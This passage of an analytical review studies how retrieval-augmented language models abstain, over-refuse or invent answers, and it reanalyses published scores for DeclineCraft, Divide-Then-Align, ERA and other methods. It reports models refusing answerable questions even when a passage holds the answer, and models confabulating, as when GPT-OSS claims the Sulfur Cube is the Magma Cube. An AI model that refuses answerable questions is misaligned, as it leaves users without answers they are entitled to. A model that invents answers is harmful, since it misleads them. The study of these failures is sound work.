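| Unanswerable: invented or guessed an answer | 50.5% | 29.8% | 36.1% |
| Answerable: attempted | 90.6% | 97.3% | 97.9% |
| Answerable: accuracy | 24.3% | 68.5% | 69.3% |

One search more than tripled the average rate of correct abstention, and the models also attempted more of the answerable questions. They had therefore become better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones, not just more cautious. Results varied widely between models. With one search, Gemma 4 31B without thinking abstained on 83.3% of the unanswerable questions and attempted 95.7% of the answerable ones, while Qwen3-Next abstained on only 13.0% of the unanswerable ones.

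Part of the gain may come from the prompt. The instructions tell the model to decline by saying that it does not know when there is no retrieval, but by saying that the provided context lacks the answer when there is, which a model may produce more readily. The retrieval prompt also tells the model to refuse if the context "or" its own knowledge lacks the answer, which it could interpret as requiring both to contain it. The earlier comparison with RefusalBench's instruction showed that wording can strongly affect refusals. Thakur and colleagues did not test the two refusal sentences separately.

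*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite effect. When nine models were given a search tool, they answered more questions correctly but abstained less when they should have. The paper's results for individual models average 53.6% correct abstention without search and 47.7% with it, though the paper prints the first average as 54.7%. More than half of the drop comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight fell by about 2.5 points on average.

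The two studies use different kinds of unanswerable question. Xie and colleagues' questions concern future events (such as who won the 2030 World Cup), rest on false premises or omit necessary details. A model can often detect the problem from the question alone, so a search adds little and may distract it. The copper horse armor question looks ordinary, and a page listing four other kinds of armor may be the first sign of a problem. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested both sets of questions on the same system.

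### Searching again

In *DeclineCraft*'s repeated search, the model reads the first five passages and labels them sufficient or insufficient. If it labels them insufficient, it writes follow-up queries and the system adds the passages they retrieve, for up to two more rounds. Compared with a single search, repeated search significantly lowered correct abstention in 30 of 40 configurations and raised it in none.

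One question is about the types of Sulfur Cube, a creature added to the game after the cut-off. With one search, GPT-OSS 120B abstained. After searching again, it found a page on the older Magma Cube, claimed that the two were the same creature and listed the Magma Cube's three sizes.

Some of the drop seems to come from the extra text alone. For 11 models, average correct abstention was 56.8% with five passages from one search, 51.7% with ten passages from one search, and 44.9% with repeated search. Going from five to ten passages therefore accounts for about five of the 12 points lost, although repeated search can supply up to 15 passages. The follow-up queries may also find more passages that seem to support an answer. The instructions for repeated search tell the model to judge whether its context is sufficient, but not whether it should answer at all. The experiment can't separate these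 causes.

Repeated search raised average accuracy on answerable questions by only 0.8 points and lowered correct abstention by 10.0 points. If correct answers and correct abstentions count equally, the extra searches raise the overall score only when fewer than about 7% of questions are unanswerable. Some models gained more accuracy, such as GPT-5 mini, which improved by 3.0 points, but its correct abstention fell by 17.6 points.

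Xie and colleagues found a similar pattern when they let o4-mini search more times. Its accuracy on answerable questions levelled off after about seven searches, while its correct abstention kept falling as the limit rose to 19. The studies' results differ for the first search, but each shows that more searching makes a model less likely to abstain.

Better passages can have a similar effect. Thakur and colleagues combined query rewriting, in which a model turns the question into several shorter searches, with reranking, in which another model reorders the results by relevance. Across 12 models, this lowered average correct abstention from 54.7% to 49.8% and raised accuracy from 70.1% to 71.4%. Correct abstention fell for every model, but the evidence for any single model is weak because only three of the 60 comparisons between alternative search methods and the default were statistically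 significant. Plain keyword search had the highest rate of correct abstention, 59.4%, but its accuracy averaged only 65.7%. Retrieving closely related pages may help with answerable questions but make wrong substitutions more likely on the others.

### Thinking, size and release date

Without retrieval, turning on thinking lowered correct abstention by an average of 14 points. The drop was significant for eight of the 13 models, and none improved significantly. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate fell from 45.0% to 6.7%.

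Thakur and colleagues compared each model's replies to the same questions with thinking on and off. Turning thinking on changed 372 abstentions into premise denials and only 51 premise denials into abstentions. Of the abstentions lost, 54.6% became premise denials and the rest became attempted answers. A model that reasons at length may go through the items it knows, fail to find the one in the question and conclude that it doesn't exist, although the study didn't examine the models' reasoning.

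With one search, thinking raised correct abstention by an average of 11.6 points in the six Qwen3 models and lowered it by the same amount in the other seven, so it had almost no average effect overall. Thinking also improved average accuracy on answerable questions by 3.4 points, so an operator has to test the particular model before deciding whether to use thinking.

Larger models answered more accurately, with a rank correlation of 0.60 between size and accuracy (1 would be a perfect match between the two rankings). The correlation between size and correct abstention was −0.24, which was not significant. With only 20 models, this result is compatible with anything from a fairly strong negative relationship to a weak positive one. Across all 27 models, release date was not significantly correlated with correct abstention either. These results give no reason to expect larger or newer models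 to abstain more reliably, but they don't rule out a moderate effect.

### If premise denials count as abstentions

A more lenient rule would count "that item does not exist" as declining to answer. Thakur and colleagues scored the same replies under both rules.

| Result | Abstentions only | Abstentions and premise denials |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 17.1% | 49.5% |
| One search | 56.4% | 70.2% |
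| Up to three searches | 46.4% | 63.9% |
| Configurations significantly raised by the first search | 38 of 40 | 32 of 40 |
| Configurations significantly lowered by further searches | 30 of 40 | 22 of 40 |
| Average effect of thinking without retrieval | −14 points | +1.9 points |
| Correlation with release date | −0.16, not significant | +0.47, significant |

The findings about search hold under both rules. The harm from thinking disappears under the lenient rule, because it came mostly from models that declined to answer by denying the premise. Newer models also look better under the lenient rule, since they deny premises more often. The choice of rule can also change how products compare. With one search, Command A abstains on 69.7% of the unanswerable questions and the Qwen3.5 models on 35.1%, but counting premise denials raises these figures to 72.0% and 73.9%.

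The strict rule suits a system whose users may know about things newer than its documents. But it may underestimate models that would have expressed doubt if the prompt had mentioned that their documents were old. The prompt didn't mention that the game might contain newer items, and Thakur and colleagues did not test whether adding this would reduce premise denials. An operator could easily test this by adding the collection's date to the prompt. Until someone does, it makes sense to report abstentions and premise denials separately, so that readers can apply either rule.

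### What the test leaves out

All the questions are about one video game, whose wiki has unusually clear records of when things changed. They are also about new items, unlike the AbstentionBench questions whose answers have changed. A system could therefore do fairly well on them by checking whether the passages mention the item in the question, yet still repeat outdated facts about familiar things, such as the old list of eight allergens.

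Language models wrote, checked and graded most of the material, and three of them were also tested. Gemma 4 31B, which had the best balance between abstaining and attempting, had also checked the questions. This might have favoured it, because it had already judged that the old passages didn't answer the unanswerable questions. However, it still abstained on 84.1% of the unanswerable questions in a pilot where a different model did the checking. The three models that graded accuracy ranked the systems almost identically, but their average scores differed by up to 12.1 points, so the order of the systems is more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

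All the searches used the same index, with passages of about 1,500 characters and one embedding model, which turns text into vectors. The default search missed the intended passage for 9% of answerable questions. Abstaining may be right for some of these, but the test counts it as a failure to attempt, so an attempt rate of 99% is not necessarily better than one of 95%.

Thakur and colleagues chose mostly open-weight models because of cost. They tested no Claude, Grok or GPT-6 models, only the mini and nano versions of GPT-5, and only Flash and Flash-Lite versions of Gemini. The best systems now in use may therefore abstain more or less often than the tested models did on average. Testing them will probably require new questions, because a model trained on text from 2026 could have learned about copper horse armor from the wiki.

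## Scoring answers and abstentions together

After labelling the questions, a tester has to reduce several thousand replies to a few scores, and the choice of scores can determine which system ranks first. Sun and colleagues report nine scores for each system, all calculated from one table of counts with the cells as rows and the kinds of reply as columns. Rebuilding that table makes it much easier to see what each score measures.

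### Rebuilding the counts

Sun and colleagues published only percentages for their 3,000-question test of systems based on LLaMA-2-7B. The counts below are calculated from those percentages, so some could be off by a few questions because of rounding.

RAAT, a system trained to cope with unhelpful passages, never abstained. It correctly answered 46.2% of all questions and 70.2% of the answerable ones. Dividing the first figure by the second shows that 65.8% of the questions, or about 1,975, were answerable, which leaves about 1,025 in the "neither" cell.

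Sun and colleagues then used their Divide-Then-Align method to train RAAT to abstain. The trained model correctly answered 1,258 of the 1,975 answerable questions (63.7%). Those answers were 65.5% of its attempts, so it attempted 1,920 questions and abstained on the other 1,080. It abstained on 666 of the questions in the "neither" cell (65.0%), so the other 414 abstentions were on answerable questions.

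| Cell | Credited answers | Uncredited answers | Abstentions | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable (both, model-only, passages-only) | 1,258 | 303 | 414 | 1,975 |
| Neither | 0 | 359 | 666 | 1,025 |
| All | 1,258 | 662 | 1,080 | 3,000 |

The 303 uncredited answers in the top row are wrong. The 359 answers in the "neither" cell may include some correct ones, because this scoring gives no credit for any answer there. The next table defines the nine scores and derives most of them from the counts.

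| Score | What it counts | Out of | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Credited answers and right abstentions | All questions | 1,924 / 3,000 = 64.1% |
| Answer recall | Credited answers | Answerable questions | 1,258 / 1,975 = 63.7% |
| Answer precision | Credited answers | All attempts | 1,258 / 1,920 = 65.5% |
| Answer F1 | Harmonic mean of answer precision and recall | | 64.6% |
| Denoise rate | Right answers in the model-only cell | Model-only questions | 68.9% (published) |
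| Context utilization rate | Right answers in the passages-only cell | Passages-only questions | 52.8% (published) |
| Abstention recall | Right abstentions | Questions in the "neither" cell | 666 / 1,025 = 65.0% |
| Abstention precision | Right abstentions | All abstentions | 666 / 1,080 = 61.7% |
| Abstention F1 | Harmonic mean of abstention precision and recall | | 63.3% |

The harmonic mean of precision P and recall R is 2PR/(P + R), which is low whenever either is low. Every derived score matches the published score to the last digit.

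Calculating the denoise and context utilization rates requires splitting the top row into its three cells. Sun and colleagues give the split for the full pool but not for this sample. If the sample has the same proportions as the pool, the trained model answered about 92% of the questions in the "both" cell correctly, compared with 53% in the passages-only cell. The answer recall of 63.7% averages these very different results.

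### What each score leaves out

Accuracy treats a wrong answer and a needless abstention as equally bad. If the trained model had abstained on the 303 answerable questions it got wrong, its accuracy would still be 64.1%. Most users would prefer that version, since it gives fewer wrong answers. Its answer precision would rise from 65.5% to 77.8%, but its abstention precision would fall from 61.7% to 48.2%.

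Answer recall ignores the "neither" cell, so inventing answers there doesn't lower it. Precision has the opposite weakness, because a system can score well by rarely attempting what is being measured. On ConFiQA, the test with false passages, Sun and colleagues gave RAAT three worked examples in its prompt. Its abstention precision was 100%, but it abstained on only 1.76% of the unanswerable questions, about 12 of them.

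Zhou and colleagues define the over-refusal rate as the share of answerable questions on which the system abstains. None of the nine scores gives this rate directly. For the trained model, it is 414 out of 1,975, or 21%.

Several of the scores also depend on the mix of questions. If only 10% of the questions were unanswerable, instead of 34%, and the trained model behaved the same way within each group, its abstention precision would fall from 61.7% to about 26%. This is because more of the questions would be answerable, and the model needlessly abstains on some of those. If fewer than about 9% were unanswerable, RAAT would be more accurate than the trained model, even though it never abstains. An operator who knows roughly how often the sources fail in practice should therefore reweight the cells before comparing systems.

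### Scores that silence can earn

A program that always replied "I don't know" would have perfect abstention recall on these 3,000 questions. Its abstention precision would be 34.2%, the share of questions that are unanswerable, and its abstention F1 would be 0.51. Sun and colleagues tried three ways of making RAAT abstain when it seemed unsure, and all three had a lower abstention F1. Asking the model whether its own answer was correct, a method called P(True), scored 0.11. Abstaining when the model gave some word of its answer a low probability scored 0.37, and taking a vote among ten answers scored 0.25.

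These methods score badly mainly because they abstain too rarely. When the voting method abstained, it was right to do so 58.4% of the time, a much higher rate than a program that always abstains would get. P(True) had the more basic problem that its abstentions were right only 32.1% of the time, no better than if it had chosen questions at random.

If a share q of the questions is unanswerable, always abstaining has an abstention F1 of

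2q / (1 + q)

This gives 0.46 when 30% of the questions are unanswerable, as in *DeclineCraft*, and 0.67 when half of them are. An abstention F1 of 0.6 could therefore be better than always abstaining on one test and worse on another. The trained model's 0.63 is clearly above the 0.51 that always abstaining would score here, but the gap is smaller than the model's score alone suggests.

### Charging for wrong answers

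Counting right answers alone has the opposite bias. By that measure, RAAT beats the trained model by 1,386 to 1,258. But RAAT also gave 1,614 uncredited answers, compared with 662. If each uncredited answer costs k points, the two systems tie when

1,386 − 1,614k = 1,258 − 662k

which gives k = 128/952, or about 0.13. In the terms used by Kalai and colleagues, that penalty corresponds to a confidence threshold of only 12%. Anyone who minds a wrong answer even a seventh as much as they value a right one should prefer the trained model.

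A stronger rival is the version of RAAT that Sun and colleagues trained further on their own data before applying the voting method. It gave about 1,452 credited answers and 1,411 uncredited ones, which raises the break-even penalty to about 0.26.

Larger penalties change the order again. The table adds a version of RAAT trained with ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which taught it to copy the preferred replies but not to learn from the rejected ones. The scores are calculated from the published rates.

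| System | Credited | Uncredited | Abstained | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAAT | 1,386 | 1,614 | 0 | 1,386 | −228 | −1,842 | −5,070 |
| RAAT with Divide-Then-Align | 1,258 | 662 | 1,080 | 1,258 | 596 | −66 | −1,390 |
| RAAT with supervised fine-tuning | 739 | 330 | 1,931 | 739 | 409 | 79 | −581 |
| Always abstain | 0 | 0 | 3,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each column has a different winner. The cautious fine-tuned model scores highest at a penalty of 2, although it gives little more than half as many right answers as RAAT. At a penalty of 4, abstaining on every question scores higher than any system in the table.

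This is because a system's total is above zero only if its answer precision exceeds the confidence threshold k/(1 + k). The trained model has a precision of 65.5%, so it is worth using only if the threshold is below 65.5%, which means a penalty k below 1.9. Operators can quickly check whether they would be better off without a system by comparing its precision with the threshold.

Do Rosario and colleagues used a penalty of 4, which corresponds to a threshold of 80%, to compare three commercial RAG products. Gemini answered correctly in 96.8% of trials, OpenAI in 94.8% and CustomGPT.ai in 86.6%. Their precision when they answered was similar, between 97.0% and 98.0%, but they abstained in 0.2%, 3.3% and 11.1% of trials respectively. The penalty moved OpenAI into first place, with an average score of 0.862, ahead of Gemini at 0.793 and CustomGPT.ai at 0.767. OpenAI's model without retrieval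 scored −1.933 because about 55% of its replies were wrong.

A penalty score is easy to compute because it requires only the reference answers, not the cell labels. However, it gives every abstention zero points, whether or not the answer was in the document collection. CustomGPT.ai abstained 289 times when the answer was in the collection and 45 times when it was not. The penalty score therefore complements the over-refusal rate but can't replace it.

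### Telling the system the penalty

Kalai and colleagues want the test to state its threshold in the prompt, much as India's JEE and older versions of the American SAT told candidates that wrong answers would lose marks. A single model could then adapt to each threshold and might be best at all of them. If the threshold is hidden, systems that abstain often and systems that rarely abstain will do well at different penalties, and no imperfect system can be best at every one. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) have since published their case against accuracy-based testing in *Nature*, as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

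*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested 11 leading models with such instructions. In one version, a right answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned 0 and a wrong answer lost 100, so a model should have answered only if it was more than 99% sure. Do Rosario and colleagues, by contrast, didn't tell the products about the penalty, because they wanted to measure how each product behaves as sold. They later found that the OpenAI and Gemini products had been instructed to decline when the documents lacked the answer, but that CustomGPT.ai's product had not, so the comparison partly reflects differences in the prompts.

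Under the rule of Kalai and colleagues, a mistake at a threshold of 0.99 loses 99 points, so when a test uses several thresholds, a few such mistakes could outweigh everything else in the average. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) avoids this by giving 1 − τ points for a right answer, −τ for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention, where τ is the threshold. At τ = 0.85, a right answer earns 0.15 points and a mistake loses 0.85. The difference between the two is 1 point at every threshold. The expected score from answering is p − τ, where p is the chance of being right, so the best decision is still to answer only when p is above τ.

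Neither version gives the model the value of p, so a model that estimates p at 90% when it is right half the time will follow the instruction and still lose points.

### Risk and coverage

A system that produces a confidence score for each answer can be tested at every threshold at once. Risk is the share of its answers that are wrong. Lowering the confidence needed to answer usually raises both risk and coverage, the share of questions answered, and plotting one against the other gives a risk–coverage curve. In this notation, the average penalty score per question is

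coverage × [1 − (1 + k) × risk]

so a tester can find the best point on the curve for any k.

RAAT has a coverage of 100% and a risk of 53.8%. If it abstained at random, coverage would fall but risk would stay at about 53.8%, so a useful confidence score has to produce a risk-coverage curve below that level. The model trained with Divide-Then-Align has a coverage of 64% and a risk of 34.5%. A filter that discarded only RAAT's uncredited answers would have a risk of 27.8% at the same coverage. The trained model therefore achieves roughly three-quarters of the possible reduction in risk, although its training also changed some of the answers.

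A model that only answers or abstains gives a single point rather than a curve of accuracy against coverage. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes that training with a fixed penalty has this limitation, because each penalty sets one balance between accuracy and coverage. An operator who later wants a more cautious system would have to retrain the model or add a separate confidence measure.

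*AB-RAG* (2026) used a confidence threshold to split a system's TriviaQA answers into two groups. Of the high-confidence answers, 57.6% exactly matched the reference. None of the 61 low-confidence answers did, so the system could have withheld them without losing any answers that were right by exact match. The same method separated right from wrong answers less cleanly for a mid-sized Llama model, where 22.2% of the low-confidence answers were right.

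Risk–coverage curves depend only on the order in which confidence ranks the answers. Halving every confidence score would leave the curve unchanged, but a system set to answer only when its confidence is above 80% would never answer. The Brier score depends on the confidence values themselves. It is the average of (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and a system that always states 50% confidence gets 0.25.

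Zhou and colleagues measured the Brier score of a Llama model, taking its confidence from how often 16 sampled answers agreed. The model scored 0.127 without passages, 0.192 with ten unhelpful passages and 0.026 when one of the ten contained the answer. They left out refusals because a refusal has no answer whose confidence can be checked. A system that refuses nearly every question can therefore still get a good Brier score, so the score needs to be reported with coverage.

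Some training rewards combine confidence with correctness. *CalibraRL* (2026) starts from +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, then subtracts a multiple of the squared error in the model's confidence, so a confident mistake scores lower than a hesitant one.

### Combining the two F1 scores

Shin and colleagues wanted one number that neither silence nor constant answering could win. Their Overall F1 is the harmonic mean of answer F1 and abstention F1:

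Overall F1 = 2 × F1(answer) × F1(abstain) / (F1(answer) + F1(abstain))

A system that always abstains has an answer F1 of zero, and one that never abstains has an abstention F1 of zero, so both get an Overall F1 of zero. On Qwen3-8B, Shin and colleagues report an Overall F1 of 0.545 for their ERA method and 0.465 for Divide-Then-Align.

Random abstention still scores surprisingly well. Suppose a program tossed a coin for each of the 3,000 LLaMA-2-7B questions and replaced RAAT's answer with "I don't know" on heads. On average, the answer F1 would be 0.40 and the abstention F1 0.41, for an Overall F1 of 0.40. Applying the same formula to Sun and colleagues' results gives 0.44 for the word-probability method, 0.35 for the voting method and 0.18 for P(True). Random abstention therefore beats the voting method and P(True), largely because it abstains more often.

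Overall F1 also can't be adjusted for how serious a mistake would be. The trained model scores 0.64 whether its users are playing a quiz or checking a label for allergens. Overall F1 works reasonably well as a summary for research comparisons, but an operator choosing a system would learn more from the penalty score at a suitable k.

### Do the replies add up?

Every reply is either an attempt or an abstention, so the two must add up to the number of questions. Published rates are enough to check this. Answer recall and answer precision have the same numerator, so dividing recall by precision gives the number of attempts per answerable question. The abstention rates work in the same way, which gives

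answerable share × (answer recall ÷ answer precision) + unanswerable share × (abstention recall ÷ abstention precision) = 1

For the model trained with Divide-Then-Align on LLaMA-2-7B, the total is 0.640 + 0.360 = 1.000. The totals for Sun and colleagues' three confidence methods are also within 1% of the correct value.

Shin and colleagues don't report what share of their 3,000 test questions is answerable. However, their Qwen3-8B results for ERA are consistent with a share of 71.7%, and those for Divide-Then-Align with 71.5%. This close agreement suggests that the share is about that size, so the table uses 71.5% for every method. "Logprob" abstains when the average log-probability of the answer's words falls below a threshold, and "self-evaluation" asks the model in words whether its answer is correct.

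| Method on Qwen3-8B | Answer recall ÷ precision | Abstention recall ÷ precision | Share of questions accounted for |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERA | 1.17 | 0.57 | 100% |
| Divide-Then-Align | 1.06 | 0.84 | 100% |
| Self-evaluation | 1.37 | 0.12 | 101% |
| Self-consistency | 0.49 | 2.22 | 98% |
| Logprob, threshold −2 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 26% |
| Logprob, threshold −1 | 0.21 | 1.91 | 70% |
| P(True), threshold 0.5 | 0.22 | 1.31 | 53% |
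| P(True), threshold 0.7 | 0.14 | 2.50 | 81% |
| P(True), threshold 0.9 | 0.01 | 3.37 | 97% |

Both Logprob rows and two of the P(True) rows clearly fail. At a threshold of −2, the Logprob rates imply about 708 attempts and 76 abstentions, which leaves more than 2,200 questions unaccounted for. Using a different share of answerable questions could not correct that total, because both of the row's ratios are below 1. P(True) at 0.9 comes close to the right total, but it abstained on nearly every question, so even a badly wrong count of attempts would barely change the total. Logprob and P(True) also fail on Llama 3.1 8B, while self-evaluation and self-consistency pass.

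The appendix doesn't explain the missing replies. One possibility, though only a guess, is that answer precision in these rows means the share of right answers that fell on answerable questions, not the share of attempts that were right. That would fit the figure, which stays at about 93% for both Logprob thresholds.

The discrepancy matters because correcting it could change the ranking. If Logprob abstained only 76 times at the −2 threshold, its answer precision would be about 23%, and it would perform even worse than its printed Overall F1 of 0.153 suggests. If it made only 708 attempts, it must have abstained on at least 808 of the roughly 855 unanswerable questions. Its Overall F1 would then be about 0.49, ahead of Divide-Then-Align but still behind ERA. The near-constant precision makes the first reading more likely, but only the stored replies could confirm which is correct.

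The paper also defines answer recall inconsistently. Its formula counts the answerable questions that the system attempts, while the description beside it refers to correct answers. Under the formula, a system that always answered would have perfect recall even if every answer were wrong. The reported scores probably follow the description. ERA's results imply that it abstained on about 139 of the 2,145 answerable questions, so it attempted roughly 94% of them, but its printed recall is 62.2%. The adding-up check gives the same result under either definition because the numerator cancels out.

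The abstention F1 scores printed for P(True) on Llama 3.1 8B don't match the precision and recall beside them. The printed scores are 0.268, 0.293 and 0.222 at the three thresholds, but the printed precision and recall give 0.399, 0.490 and 0.530. Correcting only those values would raise the method's Overall F1 from at most 0.37 to between 0.45 and 0.49. That would still be below ERA's 0.604 and Divide-Then-Align's 0.524, but by much less than the printed scores suggest.

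### A right answer in the "neither" cell

None of these checks can settle how to score a right answer to a question labeled as unanswerable from either source. Sun et al. and Shin et al. treat such an answer as a lucky guess and give it no credit, but the label may be wrong.

Zhou and colleagues' table of labels and replies includes a category for correct answers to questions the model should have refused. They attribute such mismatches to the threshold used in repeated sampling and to the model's sensitivity to prompts. Both explanations suggest that the label was wrong, not that the model guessed luckily. Zhou and colleagues also found that unhelpful passages made models more accurate on "weakly known" questions, which they label as ones the model should refuse. An irrelevant passage may sometimes help the model recall an answer, although they don't establish the cause.

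These answers can affect a comparison even if they are rare. Suppose 10% of the answers in the "neither" cell were actually right. Crediting them would add about 36 right answers for the model trained with Divide-Then-Align and about 102 for RAAT, which answers every question. The break-even penalty between the two would rise from 0.13 to about 0.22.

The results from do Rosario and colleagues show the effect more directly. In the table, the scores before the slash are the published ones, which penalize correct answers to the 18 questions the collection does not cover. The scores after the slash are calculated by giving those answers a point like any other correct answer.

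| Penalty | OpenAI | Gemini | CustomGPT.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.925 / 0.929 | 0.916 / 0.938 | 0.840 / 0.844 |
| 2 | 0.904 / 0.910 | 0.875 / 0.908 | 0.815 / 0.821 |
| 4 | 0.862 / 0.872 | 0.793 / 0.848 | 0.767 / 0.777 |
| 9 | 0.757 / 0.777 | 0.588 / 0.698 | 0.645 / 0.665 |

According to do Rosario and colleagues, OpenAI leads at every penalty and Gemini falls to last at a penalty of 9. Crediting the right answers puts Gemini first at a penalty of 1 and keeps it second at 9. These changes come from only 33 of Gemini's 3,000 replies, which were right answers in 53 attempts at open-ended factual questions. That is far more than Gemini would get right by chance.

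The scoring by do Rosario and colleagues penalizes such answers because they suspect that a product that answers questions about public facts from memory would invent answers about a company's private files, which its memory doesn't cover. They say their data don't test this.

Real guesses don't need a separate penalty, because a penalty for wrong answers already discourages them. Sun and colleagues' worry about encouraging speculation is therefore a fair objection to scoring by accuracy alone, but a weaker objection to a score that penalizes wrong answers.

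Repeating the questions can help separate the two cases. A tester can put every question in the "neither" cell to the system ten more times, with the same passages. If a system had a 20% chance of guessing the answer each time, it would be right in at least nine of the ten trials only about four times in a million. A question that reaches this pass mark probably has a wrong label, unless it has few possible answers and the system favours one of them. The tester should fix the pass mark in advance and repeat all the questions, not just those the system first got right, so that luck does not influence the labels.

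A person should check each question that passes to see if the passages contain a clue or the model seems to know the fact. Until then, it is safest to leave these questions out of the main score and report them separately. In an either-source test, the remaining right answers can earn a point like any others, as long as wrong answers carry a penalty. In a passages-only test, these same answers count as failures.

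## Why refusing despite good evidence is an error

Suppose the search adds a current table of nine allergens to the older model's prompt and the model still replies "I don't know". This reply misreports what the system has and wastes the search, because the table gives the system grounds for an answer. A tester who checked only the model's memory would call the reply honest, since the model never learned that number.

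Sun and colleagues teach their models to refuse with a fixed sentence: "This question is beyond the scope of my knowledge and the references." That sentence is false whenever the model knows the answer or the references contain it, so they treat it as a bad reply in their training data except when neither is the case.

Refusals hurt operators most in the passages-only cell, where the answer is in the retrieved passages but not in the model's memory, because these questions are the reason to run a search. For LLaMA-2-7B on Natural Questions, 2,125 of the 2,369 answerable questions fall in this cell, and labels based only on the model's memory would reward refusing all of them.

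Refusals in the model-only cell have a different cause: useless passages lead the model to withhold an answer it would have given without them. The denoise rate falls when this happens, and the context utilization rate falls when the system refuses in the passages-only cell. Both rates also fall when the system answers wrongly, so a tester should count the refusals in each cell as well.

Some models often refuse needlessly. In *LIT-RAGBench*, Claude Sonnet 4 abstained on 25.9% of the main questions despite having enough information, compared with 21.3% for Llama-3.1-8B and 12.0% for the much larger Qwen3-235B Thinking. These averages don't show why the models abstained.

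### Adding one helpful passage

Zhou and colleagues separated them by controlling which passages each model received. They used short factual questions that one document can answer, and tested Qwen models on Chinese questions and LLaMA models on English ones, most with around 7 billion parameters. They took the helpful passages from the datasets and found the unhelpful ones by searching for text that resembled the question in wording and meaning. Their main comparison gave each model no passages, ten unhelpful passages, or one helpful passage among nine unhelpful ones.

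Each question received one of Gekhman and colleagues' four grades. A model should answer "highly known" and "maybe known" questions from memory, and questions with the other two grades count as unknown.

They also trained the models to refuse, using two methods. R-tuning finds the questions that a model answers wrongly without passages and trains it to reply "I don't know" to them. In-context fine-tuning puts passages into the training prompts, and Zhou and colleagues tried four versions:

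- With unhelpful passages only, the target is the right answer if the model knows it and "I don't know" otherwise.
- With helpful passages only, the target is always the right answer.
- With both kinds in each prompt, the target is again always the right answer.
- A mixed version combines the examples from the first and third versions.

The published rates for Qwen-2.5-7B fit a test of 300 questions, 152 known and 148 unknown. The table gives counts calculated from those rates.

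| Training | Ten unhelpful passages: known / unknown questions refused | One helpful passage: known / unknown questions refused | One helpful passage: unknown questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54 / 55 | 0 / 0 | 109 |
| R-tuning | 103 / 112 | 10 / 11 | 101 |
| In-context, unhelpful | 41 / 86 | 26 / 43 | 72 |
| In-context, helpful | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 107 |
| In-context, both kinds | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 103 |
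| In-context, mixed | 3 / 15 | 0 / 0 | 104 |

Without passages, the untrained model refused none of the known questions. With ten unhelpful passages, it refused 54 of them, an over-refusal rate of 35.5%. It refused almost the same share of the unknown questions, 37%, so whether it refused depended very little on whether it knew the answer.

R-tuning raised over-refusal to 67.8%. It also produced more correct refusals, so two of the usual scores still improved, with accuracy rising from 29.0% to 45.7% and refusal F1 from 0.341 to 0.579. But refusing all 300 questions would have given an accuracy of 49.3%. In the longer version of their paper, Zhou and colleagues suggest that R-tuning mainly teaches a model to refuse based on its internal state, not to resist noisy passages.

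With one helpful passage, the untrained model refused nothing and correctly answered 73.8% of the unknown questions. This percentage, called the context utilization rate, fell to 68.2% after R-tuning and to 59.1% after in-context training on unhelpful passages. The last figure may be too high, because the study's other scores imply 72 correct answers out of 148, or 48.6%. For the other five models, the same calculation matches the reported rate to within 0.2 points.

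Refusals don't explain all of R-tuning's loss of eight right answers, since the three in-context versions lost between two and six without refusing anything here. R-tuning's loss is therefore weak evidence on its own. The model trained on unhelpful passages gives a much clearer result. It refused 43 of the 148 unknown questions (29%), although a passage in the prompt contained the answer. Its training had rewarded refusal whenever it could not answer from memory and had never included a passage that could help.

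### How the wrong label hides the error

Zhou and colleagues kept the same labels after adding the helpful passage, so refusing a question labeled unknown still counted as correct. Under that scoring, the model trained on unhelpful passages had the best refusal F1, 0.573, and the untrained model scored 0. The researchers therefore advise caution in interpreting these scores.

Every prompt contains a helpful passage, so all 300 questions are answerable and every refusal is an error. When the questions are relabelled accordingly, the untrained model's accuracy stays at 86.3%, because it refused nothing. R-tuning falls from the published 83.0% to 79.3%, and in-context training on unhelpful passages falls from 78.7% to 64.3%. Under the old labels, the gap between that last model and the untrained one appeared about two-thirds smaller.

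### Comparing confidence with and without passages

Could a system notice that the passages have shaken an answer it already had? Zhou and colleagues tried a two-stage method that measures uncertainty twice. Write U_model for the model's uncertainty without passages and U_RAG for its uncertainty with them. The change is

ΔU = U_RAG − U_model

In the first stage, the system compares U_model with one threshold to judge whether the model knows the answer, and ΔU with another to judge what the passages have added. In the second stage, it considers refusing only if the first stage classed the question as unknown. The researchers chose all the thresholds on separate development questions. The table compares their method with a single uncertainty threshold, using ten unhelpful passages.

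| Training | Single threshold: over-refusal / accuracy | Two stages: over-refusal / accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% / 43.7% | 28.2% / 52.3% |
| In-context, unhelpful | 46.2% / 67.3% | 17.6% / 72.9% |
| In-context, helpful | 24.3% / 68.3% | 10.6% / 69.7% |

The method cut over-refusal by more than half for every model and raised accuracy, but the figures for the untrained model look doubtful. It refused 28.2% of known questions and got 10.4% wrong, which leaves 61.4% right. That should give an answer F1 of at least 0.45, but the paper reports 0.240. The figures for the two trained models are much closer to being consistent.

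The main results for this method cover only unhelpful passages, so they show that it can protect answers that come from memory, but not that it prevents refusals in the passages-only cell. That would be worth testing, because Zhou and colleagues also found that models given one helpful passage were mostly under-confident, and a fixed confidence threshold would withhold some of their correct answers.

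### The passage may be wrong

The strongest objection to counting these refusals as errors is that the system doesn't have the tester's labels for which passages are true, and a false passage can look just as good as a true one. Penalizing a refusal because the passage turned out to be true judges the system on information it didn't have. If many passages are false, a suitably cautious system will also refuse to answer from some true ones.

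Experiments that plant false answers show how serious this problem is. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) collected more than 1,200 questions, each with a document containing the answer, in six subjects including drug doses, sports records and news. They changed the answers in the documents by varying amounts. The table covers only cases where exactly one source was right.

| Model | Followed a wrong document when memory was right | Kept a wrong memory when the document was right |
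|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 5.1% |
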